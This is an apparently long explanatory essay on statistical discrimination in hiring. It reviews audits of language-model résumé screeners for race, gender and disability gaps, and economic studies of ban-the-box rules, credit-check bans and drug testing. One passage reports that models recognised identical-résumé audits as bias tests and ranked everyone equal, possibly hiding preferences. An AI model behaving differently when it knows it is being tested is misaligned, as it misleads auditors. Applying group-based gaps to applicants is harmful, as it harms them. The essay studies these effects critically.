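Better predictions can also change how people judge applicants. In a field experiment by Avery and co-authors (2024), evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap disappeared when they saw the applicants' AI scores. This fits a false belief about women, or uncertainty about individual applicants, better than a fixed dislike of women. Alternatively, the evaluators might simply have deferred to the scores. Recruiters in Cowgill's experiment did something similar. Excluding applicants who had withdrawn, they agreed with 85% of the screener's choices when they knew about them and 60% when they did not.

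## Language models as screeners

A prompted language model is not trained on a particular employer's records, but it can still score otherwise identical résumés differently because of the applicant's name. Researchers have tested dozens of models for this, and their results conflict on which groups benefit. It is even harder to tell whether the models are doing anything like statistical discrimination.

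### Which groups the models favor

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with the kind of correspondence audit that economists use on employers. They took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer that candidate a phone screen.

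GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points Gao and colleagues cite for human recruiters in the field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 firms. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favored men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

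These averages don't show how often a name changed the decision. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favor of Black names, gave the two candidates different answers in about 15% of pairs. The totals imply that it favored the candidate with the White name in roughly 40% of those pairs. A different name could therefore affect an individual applicant's result more often than the 3-point gap suggests, and in either direction.

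The claim that bias reversed between generations rests on a single older model, and another audit of GPT-3.5 found the opposite result for gender. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), an article by An and co-authors on the economics site VoxDev, describes how five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five favored women, and GPT-3.5 gave women 0.45 points more than men with the same qualifications. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but An's team also asked for a score, while the other team asked for a yes or no.

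Race and gender interacted in An and co-authors' results. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Averaged over both genders, Black candidates scored only about 0.07 points lower than White candidates, so an audit of race alone would have shown little of the penalty for Black men. Most of the other models penalized Black men too. Even small differences on a 100-point scale can change who advances, because many candidates score close to any given cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men's chance of advancing fell by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's rose by 1.7.

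Embedding models, a different kind of model, showed a much stronger preference for White names. They convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, so a screener can rank résumés by how close they are to the job description. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three of these models on over 500 résumés in nine occupations and selected the closest 10% for each job. White names were significantly overrepresented in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. When only men were compared, White names were preferred in every test.

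The result depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to match the two groups' shares of the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The first set may better predict outcomes for real applicants, whose names do differ in frequency. But the second set suggests the models were responding largely to how common a name was.

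The evidence from India is mixed as well. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another that found no significant effect from changing the gender, caste and region suggested by names in interview transcripts.

### How the audit affects the answer

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined how much of this disagreement comes from the audits themselves. They put 40 names on 12 invented applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage. Five recent models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it against three others. None of 36 planned comparisons between a group and White applicants remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than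 those with White names, but received a yes 0.2 percentage points less often.

A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as race or gender. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are not sufficient to establish that the order effect is larger. An auditor who always listed the White name first would measure the effects of race and order together. Rewording the instructions made no difference. It first appeared to, but Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the Black and White names in the reworded test had been attached to different applications.

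Their experiment also shows why an obvious bias test may reveal little. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The equal rankings might have concealed a preference, but the models also ranked candidates equal whenever the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood. Rankings of applications that differed in quality were more informative, because the models then mentioned fairness only about 2% of the time. With extra data, these rankings ruled out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black names in hiring.

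Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings, while Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 applications and mostly tested different models, so the smaller study doesn't refute the larger one. The two studies share one model, Qwen3.5-397B, which favored Black names by about a point in Gao and colleagues' audit. Across Vohra and Ravikiran's five models together, the plausible range for the yes-or-no gap ran from 0.5 points against Black names to 0.2 points in their favor. A one-point gap in one model and one setup is therefore poor evidence of what another employer would see.

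A yes-or-no audit can also fail when nearly everyone passes. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that most models shortlisted every candidate. The résumés had no names, but models could still infer ethnicity from the remaining text. Even so, any effect common to the minority groups was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. As with the gendered words in German résumés, a model may be able to infer a trait without that trait affecting its scores.

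Gaps seem to be larger when the application states the applicant's group outright. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had 18 models rate applicants for a job as operations manager. The applicants all had eight years of relevant experience and strong performance reviews, and differed only in race, gender, age, citizenship and whether they had a degree. White men without degrees received the lowest average rating, 92.71 out of 100, and Black women with degrees received the highest, 3.66 points more.

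The separate effects of degree, race and gender account for almost the entire gap, although the title suggests that models single out White men without degrees. Having a degree added 2.13 points, being Black 1.14 and being a woman 0.37, for a total of 3.64. More than half of the gap is therefore due to the degree. An employer might have a reason to value a degree, but it should add little to eight years of good performance in the same kind of work. Every group's average was above 92, so a cutoff of 80 would rarely have separated them. The differences would matter more if an employer interviewed only the few highest scorers.

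### Before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared models before and after post-training to find out where such preferences come from. They used public data on skills, education and experience to invent 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of US employment. Each candidate appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled, and the résumé stated these traits. A model then made 70,800 choices, each between two candidates with different qualifications, and a regression separated the effect of each trait from that of the qualifications.

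If two candidates were otherwise equal, the 20 post-trained models would pick a woman over a man about 53% of the time, a Black candidate over a White one 52% of the time, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one 48% of the time. The nine base models favored the same groups, but all three of their rates were less than a percentage point from 50%.

Ten of the post-trained models had a base version in the sample, so the change can be attributed to post-training rather than to differences between model families. In these pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

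Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%, so those percentages are easy to misread. The base models barely responded to anything in the résumés, so their choices were close to random. When a model becomes several times more responsive to everything, a slight preference becomes a visible gap even if the relative importance of each trait stays the same. One way to adjust for this is to express each label's effect in months of work experience. By that measure, being a woman was worth an extra 3.3 months in the base models and 3.8 after post-training, and being Black was worth an extra 2.4 months and then 2.9. Being disabled counted against a candidate by the equivalent of 4.4 months before post-training and 2.6 after.

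Post-training seems to have raised the relative importance of race and gender only modestly, and lowered that of disability. The post-trained models, which employers use, still produce wider gaps between applicants than they did before post-training. But the comparison doesn't show that post-training created these preferences.

Wang, Shen and Thaler also compared the models with human employers. In a review of 169 correspondence experiments, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive replies than equally qualified White applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women received 4% more. For the post-trained models, the figures were 9% more for Black applicants, 6% fewer for disabled applicants and 13% more for women. Estimates of the racial gap among human employers vary widely, and the Fortune 500 experiment found a gap of only about 9%. The employers in these experiments were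 also filling real jobs and usually had to infer race from a name, while the models read it in a labeled box.

The reason disabled candidates fare worse is less certain. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose developer released all such data. Among 110,295 examples about safety, the share that argued for equal treatment of disabled people was 34% below the share that did so for gender and 40% below the share for race. Inside the largest Olmo model, post-training also shifted the effect of the disability label toward rejection and the effects of the gender and race labels toward selection.

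This is suggestive, but the safety examples make up only about 5% of the post-training data, and the researchers didn't retrain a model with more material about disability to see whether the penalty shrank. The disadvantage also seems to begin before post-training. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave 11 models questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying text and recorded how often they chose the stereotyped answer. All 11, including the five base models, were more prone to stereotypes about disability than about gender or race.

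### When experience is missing

Phelps's formula suggests a way to check whether any of this is statistical discrimination, because a gap that comes from inference should widen when there is less evidence about the applicant. Some of Wang, Shen and Thaler's candidates had no work experience, so their résumés also revealed less about their general skills, which the other résumés conveyed through descriptions of past jobs. The table shows how each label changed a candidate's odds of selection.

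| Label | Base models, all résumés | Post-trained, all résumés | Post-trained, some experience | Post-trained, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.6% | +12.6% | +14.6% | +10.1% |
| Black | +1.9% | +8.2% | +9.9% | +7.8% |
| Disabled | −3.4% | −6.4% | −6.9% | −11.4% |

The results for disabled candidates match the prediction. The penalty grew by more than half when the résumé contained less information, as it would if an employer expected less of disabled people and relied more on that expectation when it knew less about the candidate. The advantage for women shrank but didn't disappear. The change for Black candidates was too small to distinguish from chance across all 20 models, though it was clearer in the comparison of matched pairs.

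If the models had favored women because of a high expectation of their unseen skills, the advantage should have grown. The results look more like a combination of a bonus for the label and a low expectation about whatever the résumé leaves out. Suppose a model adds 4 points for some group but also treats its members as averaging 5 points less than others, and that the weight on individual evidence is 0.8 with work experience and 0.5 without it. The group's advantage is then

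$$4 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3 \quad \text{with experience}, \qquad 4 - 0.5 \times 5 = 1.5 \quad \text{without}$$

A group with the same low expectation and no bonus would see its penalty rise from 1 point to 2.5.

The shrinking advantage for women and Black candidates also has a simpler explanation. The models gave them slightly more credit than others for each year of experience, and a candidate with no experience can't receive that credit. Wang, Shen and Thaler estimated this pattern in a separate regression, so the shrinking advantage may be partly the same finding. Disabled candidates received slightly less credit for each year, which should have made their penalty smaller when they had no experience. It grew instead, so the disability result is the best evidence of statistical discrimination here.

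Even that evidence is imperfect, because a résumé with no jobs on it shows that the candidate has never worked, and a model may treat that fact differently for a disabled applicant. A cleaner test would hide the experience of candidates who do have some. The penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, where one might have expected weaker doubts about their ability to do the job.

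Wilson and Caliskan came close to that cleaner test by cutting résumés down to a name and a job title. The differences in selection rates grew, as statistical discrimination would predict, but became less consistent. The share of tests favoring White names fell from 85.1% with full résumés to 62.9%, while the share favoring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%. A stable belief about the two groups should have strengthened the original preference. A more likely explanation for the shift is that a name makes up more of a short text and so has more influence on the numbers an embedding model produces.

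### Different weights for the same evidence

Wang, Shen and Thaler found that general skills counted 60% to 70% more toward selection for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates than for others. Phelps's formula would produce a larger weight if evidence about a group were more reliable or if ability varied more within it. Alternatively, the models may give more credit for a skill to candidates who probably faced more obstacles to acquiring it.

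The freelance-marketplace study by Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that a female or Arabic name had almost no effect on scores. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate invented software developers on a 10-point scale for projects on Malt, a European platform. They created 10,800 profiles, one for every combination of attribute values, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. On average, a female or Arabic name changed the score by 0.002 points or less, while having too little experience lowered it by 2.25 points and having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2.

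Larger differences appeared when Hoffmann and colleagues looked at how the model used each attribute:

- If a profile matched the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points.
- If the candidate had too little experience, the penalty was 0.071 points smaller with an Arabic name than with a European man's.
- If the candidate had no track record on the platform, the penalty was 0.068 points larger.

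These results fit Aigner and Cain's account, in which noisier signals hurt a group's strong applicants and help its weak ones. The larger penalty for having no track record would also make sense if the model started from a lower average estimate for the group. So the study is consistent with Wang, Shen and Thaler on missing evidence, but not on which groups' evidence counts for more.

But the effects are tiny. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about 20 times the largest of these differences. With so many combinations of attributes, some patterns will also fit a theory by chance. The results come from only one model, and in a preliminary test where it ranked candidates side by side, demographic traits had more influence. The average gaps may therefore be larger when an employer uses rankings.

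### Learned politeness

The bonus for some labels may have nothing to do with productivity. Weeber and colleagues suspect that post-training teaches models to respond favorably to words such as "trans", much as people give answers they expect others to approve of. They gave the same short descriptions to their 11 models and to roughly 500 people per survey. In a survey about hiring in the United States, gender and race had no significant effect on people's answers. The models were less likely to hire men than women, and the Llama and Mistral models favored African Americans.

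The same models still chose stereotyped answers in the test with unanswerable questions. They also wrote more toxic continuations of Wikipedia passages about African Americans than of those about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the explicit mention of these groups rather than favoring them in general.

This would explain why models can treat a group well when its label is visible and still expect less of it when they must fill in missing information. It also fits the difference in results between Chupilkin's study, which used explicit labels, and Vohra and Ravikiran's, which used only names. But Gao and colleagues also used only names and found preferences for Black candidates in many models. Continuing a Wikipedia passage is a very different task from choosing an employee. A better test would give the same models the same résumés with a stated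 race, with only a name, and with only indirect hints.

It is also unclear whether post-training reduces the underlying stereotypes. Weeber and colleagues write that base models were more biased than post-trained ones in the question test, but this holds in their overall scores only for the two Qwen models tested in both versions. On their scale, zero means no preference for the stereotype. After post-training, the score rose from 2.2 to 11.9 for Mistral 7B and from 2.3 to 8.6 for Llama 8B. Base models often fail to give a usable answer, which could make them look less biased than they are.

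Results from older models also suggest that the answers don't come from a single estimate of productivity. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire the candidate, and what salary to offer. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, and they generally rated women higher. Yet five of the seven offered women less pay on average. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, though one model's offers in consulting differed by 11 cents.

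An employer that thought women were more productive would have no reason to pay them less, unless it expected them to accept lower offers. The models may have been following different patterns in their training data for hiring and for pay. Questions about whom to hire often appear alongside statements about fairness, while figures for men's and women's pay reflect what employers have paid.

### Are the models' beliefs accurate?

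Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate. Their candidates were invented and never did any job, so there is no performance to compare with the models' choices. Each candidate also appeared under every group label, so group membership couldn't predict hidden skills within the experiment. The models had no way to detect this, and group membership may predict hidden skills among real applicants.

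The accuracy of a screener's beliefs about a group matters partly because it changes the effect of better evidence. When those beliefs are accurate, a better test leaves the group's average estimate unchanged. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) shows that when they are false, more informative evidence also moves the group's average estimate closer to its true average. Suppose that group B averages 100 but a screener believes it averages 90. If better evidence leads the screener to raise the weight on that evidence from 0.5 to 0.8, B's average estimate rises from 95 to 98. The average estimate for a group that the screener overrates would fall in the same way.

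Several studies here measure how language models represent different groups, but none directly measures what the models imply about those groups' productivity. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models generate more than 1.5 million fictional workers in 41 occupations and compared them with US labor statistics. Black workers were underrepresented by an average of 9 percentage points, and 99.9% of the housekeepers Gemini generated were Hispanic. The models usually exaggerated an occupation's majority gender but sometimes reversed it. For example, about 20% of US software developers are women, compared with 85% of those Gemini generated.

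These figures probably overstate how wrong the models are. If most nurses are women, a model asked for one typical nurse can reasonably describe a woman every time, which doesn't mean it would estimate that 100% of nurses are women. The reversals are harder to excuse, and van der Linden and colleagues suggest that they come from efforts to make the models' output more diverse. The models were also wrong about pay. Men earned a median of $7,592 more than women in the same occupation, but three of the four models typically gave men and women the same salary.

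Models also seem to overstate how much group membership reveals about a person. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the answers models gave when playing survey respondents. A screener with the same tendency would put too much weight on the group relative to the individual. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people exaggerated real differences when guessing how other groups would interpret ambiguous material, whereas models produced differences with no basis in the groups' actual answers.

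*Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence. Xie and Xie asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans. Given only age, race and gender, it predicted nearly the same income for people with the same traits. When it was also given their occupations and past incomes, its predictions varied more, though still less than real incomes do. Xie and Xie worry that this pull toward the average will encourage statistical discrimination. But even the best possible predictions vary less than real incomes, and an employer following Phelps's formula would likewise use the group average when it had no other information. ChatGPT's predictions moved away from that average once it had evidence about individuals.

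### Whose default it is

A vendor could check a model's income predictions against people's actual incomes and use that data to train it further. But nobody has compared the judgments models make in hiring audits with job performance. A general-purpose model's default treatment of a group therefore depends on associations in ordinary text and a developer's decisions in post-training, not on how well members of that group work.

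An employer may change how it treats applicants just by updating its software. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 favored White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o mini favored Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini did not clearly favor either group. The job postings, candidates and instructions were the same each time, so the differences did not come from new information about the applicants.

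Employers also can't rely on instructions to fix the problem. Gerszberg and colleagues told their models to judge everyone fairly, or asked them to explain their answers, and neither instruction reliably narrowed the gaps. But asking for an explanation made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire any candidate.

A fuller résumé won't necessarily reduce bias. It should reduce a penalty that comes from guessing about missing skills, as it seemed to for disabled candidates, but a bonus attached to a label doesn't depend on uncertainty about the applicant. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiment, the advantage for women was larger when the résumé included work experience.

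## When employers learned more or less about applicants

If employers judge people by group because they lack better evidence, the gaps between groups should grow when employers lose evidence and shrink when they gain it. Changes in the law and in one retailer's policy have tested this in real labor markets. These changes predate today's AI screeners, and each altered only one piece of evidence, so its effect is easier to isolate.

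### Hiding criminal records

Many US job applications ask whether the applicant has been convicted of a crime. "Ban-the-box" rules make employers delay this question until after an interview or a conditional job offer. By 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had adopted some version, often only for government jobs (Kaestner and Wang, 2024, *Ban-the-Box Laws*). Supporters hoped the rules would especially help Black men, who are more likely to have criminal records. But an employer that can't ask about records might use race to guess who has one.

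Agan and Starr tested this with a correspondence audit in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications to private employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the rules took effect in 2015, mostly for entry-level jobs at chain stores and restaurants. The fictitious applicants were men of about 21 or 22, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name, and some were randomly assigned a felony conviction. At employers that had asked about records before the rules, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterward.

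The raw callback rates in an earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), show who gained and who lost at employers that removed the question:

| Applicant | Callback rate before | Callback rate after |
|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11.0% |

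Callbacks also rose by 1.3 percentage points at employers whose forms didn't change, so the rules probably didn't cause all of each increase. After adjusting for that rise, callbacks rose about 5 points for White men with records and fell 3 points for Black men without records.

The racial gap did not grow at the unaffected employers. Compared with the change there, the rules widened the gap by about 4 points. This estimate is statistically significant, but not by much, and it would be wrong if the two groups of employers were already changing how they treated race in different ways. Agan and Starr consider that unlikely, because chains usually design their forms nationally while local managers choose whom to call. The audit also can't show who would have been hired.

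### Guessing wrong

Agan and Starr argue that employers overestimated the racial difference in conviction rates. In a national survey of young men without degrees, 29.4% of Black men and 24.7% of White men had a conviction. An employer that knew this would have had only a weak reason to prefer White applicants.

The callback rates give a rough estimate of how many applicants employers assumed had records. Without the 1.3-point general rise, the later rate for Black applicants is 9.7%. That is about 70% of the way from the old rate for applicants without records (12.7%) to the old rate for those with them (8.4%), so employers were responding as if about 70% of Black applicants had records. The same calculation for White applicants gives 2%. If employers had assumed the true conviction rates, callbacks would have been about 11.4% for Black applicants and 12.6% for White applicants, a gap of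 roughly 1 point instead of 4.

This assumes that an employer's interest in an applicant falls in proportion to the suspected chance of a record, but an employer with a strict cutoff could react sharply to a small difference in that chance. Patty and Penn (2022) model such an employer in *Ban The Box?*. Some people in each group can become qualified for the job, and the employer tests every applicant. Some results prove that the applicant is qualified, some prove the opposite, and the rest are unclear. When a result is unclear, the employer has to rely on what it knows about the applicant's group.

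Suppose that 80% of people without criminal records are qualified, compared with 30% of people with records, and that unclear results are equally common among the qualified and the unqualified. Suppose also that hiring is worthwhile when an applicant is at least 50% likely to be qualified. An employer that sees records hires applicants with unclear results if they have no record and rejects them if they do. If a rule stops it from asking about records, it must judge these applicants by the average for their racial group. If it believes that 25% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants have records, it estimates that 67.5% and 65% are qualified. It hires from both groups, so the rule helps people with records and nobody else loses a job. If it wrongly believes that 80% of Black applicants have records, its estimate for them falls to 40%. It then rejects every Black applicant with an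 unclear result, including those without records, but still hires White applicants with unclear results, including those with records.

In Patty and Penn's own model, the employer's beliefs are correct, and the model accounts for race only if one applies it separately to each racial group. Even so, they find that hiding records can help or hurt the employer, the applicants or both. If the test is very precise, hiding records always hurts the employer. It helps people from the disadvantaged group when most of the population could become qualified and hurts them when few could. The employer can gain only if asking about records had discouraged some people from becoming qualified.

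A cutoff doesn't fully explain Agan and Starr's results, however, because employers mostly overlooked a much better clue to criminal records than race. Some of the fictitious applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school. In the same national survey, 43% of young men with a GED and no degree had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a high school diploma. Employers guessing accurately would have given the GED more weight than the applicant's name, but they gave it almost no weight, before or after the rules.

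### The dispute over employment

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied actual employment using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, for 2004 to 2014. They compared places that adopted ban-the-box rules at different times. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men aged 25 to 34 without college degrees, and by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men, though the second estimate is less certain.

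Several details fit statistical discrimination. The losses were larger among men who hadn't finished high school, a group more likely to have been in prison recently. Employment rose among older Black men without degrees. The losses were also larger when unemployment was high, and smaller for Black men in places where more of the population was Black. An employer can avoid a whole group and still fill its jobs only when it has plenty of other applicants.

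Later studies cast doubt on the main result. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws and repeated the analysis. The Current Population Survey still gave a similar estimate, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no detectable effect. The two results differ by more than chance would explain, and Burton and Wasser found no evidence that the makeup of the samples was responsible. Doleac and Hansen had already argued that the larger survey was less suitable because its employment questions changed in 2008. When they used only its later years, they also found a loss for young Black men, but they did that analysis before the errors were corrected.

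Kaestner and Wang extended the Current Population Survey analysis to 2019. They estimated that employment among young Black men fell by 3 to 4 percentage points in the original period and rose by 2 points from 2014 to 2019, with no statistically significant effect overall. The early loss came mainly from laws that covered only state government employees, and these restricted so few jobs that a drop of this size in total employment is hard to believe. Rules for private employers were rare until about 2014.

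Kaestner and Wang acknowledge that a tighter labor market in the later years could also explain why the loss disappeared. But on the present evidence, it seems unwise to rely on the claim that these rules reduced Black men's employment. The increase in the callback gap is better established, because Agan and Starr knew which employers had removed the question and could hold the applicants constant. The two findings are compatible because many employers were exempt and others ignored the law. In the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016.

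### Banning credit checks

Eleven US states have restricted employers' use of applicants' credit reports. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points, although Black Americans have poorer credit on average. Black workers hired after a ban were also 4 points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, which suggests that employers were choosing less suitable people.

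Bartik and Nelson's explanation is that employers' other evidence, such as interviews, is less informative about Black applicants. They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in this evidence is about 60% higher for Black applicants than for White applicants, which makes the variance about 2.6 times as large. A ban on credit checks hurts the group whose credit reports were most informative relative to that other evidence, even if those reports are worse on average.

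Phelps's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two groups both have an average productivity of 100 and a productivity variance of 100. Interviews have a noise variance of 100 for the first group and 256 for the second, while credit reports have a noise variance of 100 for both. These figures are invented, apart from the ratio of 256 to 100. An applicant who scores 120 on both the interview and the credit report is estimated at 113.3 in the first group and 111.6 in the second. If credit reports are banned, an applicant who scores 120 in the interview is estimated at 110 in the first group and 105.6 in the second. The gap between equally strong applicants grows from 1.7 points to 4.4.

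Other research complicates this account:

- **People with bad credit gained.** Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers' Credit Checks?*, found that financially distressed job-seekers found work at a rate about 28% higher after a ban. The change for everyone else was small and statistically insignificant.
- **Employers turned to other evidence.** In *"No More Credit Score"* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016), job postings asked for more education and experience after a ban, and Black workers and people under 22 ended up relatively worse off.
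- **Employers advertised fewer jobs.** Cortes, Glover and Tasci (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, estimated a 5.5% fall in vacancies in the affected occupations, with larger falls in counties where more people had poor credit. If Black job-seekers were concentrated in those counties, some of their loss could come from the shortage of openings.

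It is also unclear how much employers relied on credit reports. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie and co-authors followed people whose bankruptcies disappeared from their credit reports after the legal time limit. Their credit scores and borrowing rose substantially, but the effect on their employment and earnings was almost exactly zero. This makes a 3-point effect from banning the whole report more surprising, though it doesn't refute Bartik and Nelson, since an employer might ignore an old bankruptcy and still look at recent missed payments.

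### Adding a drug test

Drug testing gave employers more evidence about applicants. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, measured its effects using differences in when and how states regulated testing. Laws that encouraged testing raised Black employment by 7% to 30% in industries that commonly test, and raised Black workers' relative wages by 1.4% to 13%. Black men with little education gained the most. Without testing, employers appear to have hired White women in place of Black applicants.

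False beliefs seem to explain much of this. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Results Are In* (2013), Wozniak cites a national survey in which 12% of Black and 13% of White respondents reported using illegal drugs, contrary to what hiring managers believed. With rates that similar, an employer who knew them would have no reason to use race to guess who takes drugs. If a manager thought 25% of Black applicants used drugs when 12% did, a perfect test would clear 88% of them instead of the 75% the manager expected.

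The survey covered the general population, though, and job applicants may differ. The range of estimates is also wide. Some of the Black workers hired in the testing industries may have left jobs in other industries, in which case total Black employment rose by less.

### A retailer's job test

Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a personality test over the course of a year. The stores switched at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare those that had adopted the test with those that had not yet done so.

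*Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, found that the test had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on it. The median time that new hires stayed rose by at least 10%, with similar gains for minority and other workers.

Autor and Scarborough argue that the most plausible explanation is that both the test and the informal screening before it were unbiased. Managers already expected about the right average from each group, so the test scores didn't lower their opinion of minority applicants as a whole. The scores helped them choose better workers within each group.

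Escudé and colleagues' model implies that a lower average score hurts a group's prospects only if the score is lower than employers expected. The employers Wozniak studied seem to have underestimated Black applicants, so testing raised Black employment.

The retailer's managers may already have been practicing statistical discrimination before the test arrived. According to Agan and Starr, Autor and Scarborough read the unchanged minority hiring as a sign that the managers had been doing so. The result also comes from one company, where success meant staying in a retail job. A test that predicts staying may be a poor guide to how well people serve customers.

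### When the job itself is hard to judge

Employers can test how fast an applicant types, but they can't tell from a résumé whether the applicant will motivate a team. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) asked whether discrimination is worse in jobs that depend on abilities that are hard to check.

In an audit in 2016 and 2017, researchers sent 36,880 résumés from fictitious new college graduates to 9,220 job advertisements across the United States, four to each, for work in customer service, marketing, banking, insurance and similar fields. They assigned the names and qualifications at random. White men received callbacks more often than Black men, by 5.1 percentage points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. A Black man would have to send about seven applications for management jobs to get as many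 callbacks as a White man would get from five.

Braun and colleagues then gave each occupation a discretion index. With $B$ for its analytical and interpersonal demands and $P$ for how routine it is, both rescaled, the index is

$$E = \frac{B}{B+P}$$

When $E$ is high, the employer has to rely mostly on subjective judgment. In the model, subjective judgments are noisier for minority applicants, while verifiable evidence is equally accurate for everyone. The extra noise in the overall assessment of minority applicants is proportional to $E^2B$, so raising $E$ from 0.3 to 0.7 with $B$ fixed makes it more than five times as large.

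Qualifications that the researchers assigned at random provide the better test. An internship in sales and client work raised callbacks, as did a combination of programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs with little discretion, the internship narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and the skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. The original gap in those jobs was only about 2 points, so the estimates suggest that it closed entirely, although they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In jobs with a lot of discretion, the same credentials raised callbacks for White men as much as for others, and the gap remained.

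Credentials therefore seem to reduce discrimination only in jobs where employers can judge applicants mostly on such qualifications. The credentials were assigned at random, which establishes that they narrowed the gaps in routine jobs. But the job types were not random, and routine jobs differ from jobs whose applicants are hard to judge in other ways that might explain the different results. For example, customers' prejudice could matter more in jobs that depend on personal relationships. Programming skill may also be the main thing an employer needs to know about a data clerk, but only a small part of what it needs to know about a manager.

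The employer in Braun and colleagues' model also differs somewhat from Phelps's. A rational employer that knew its impressions of minority applicants were noisier would give those impressions less weight. Braun and colleagues point out that this adjustment would weaken their model's prediction or even reverse it. They assume instead that employers rely on impressions, even unreliable ones, because the job calls for qualities like leadership. If they are right, part of the gap is a mistake that better-calibrated software could avoid.

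### What employers learn after hiring

If an employer judges workers by group when it hires them, that judgment should gradually lose its influence on their pay as the employer observes their work. Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret developed a test of this idea in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2001), following young American men who had taken an armed forces aptitude test. Researchers could see the scores, but employers generally could not.

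Education became less important to the men's pay as they gained work experience, and the hidden test scores became more important. This is what one would expect if employers first judge people by their credentials and then find out how able they are.

The pay gap between Black and White men tended to widen with experience, while the effect of education on pay declined. If employers had made full use of race at the start, the racial gap should have been largest for new workers and then declined too. Altonji and Pierret concluded that employers were not making full use of the information in race.

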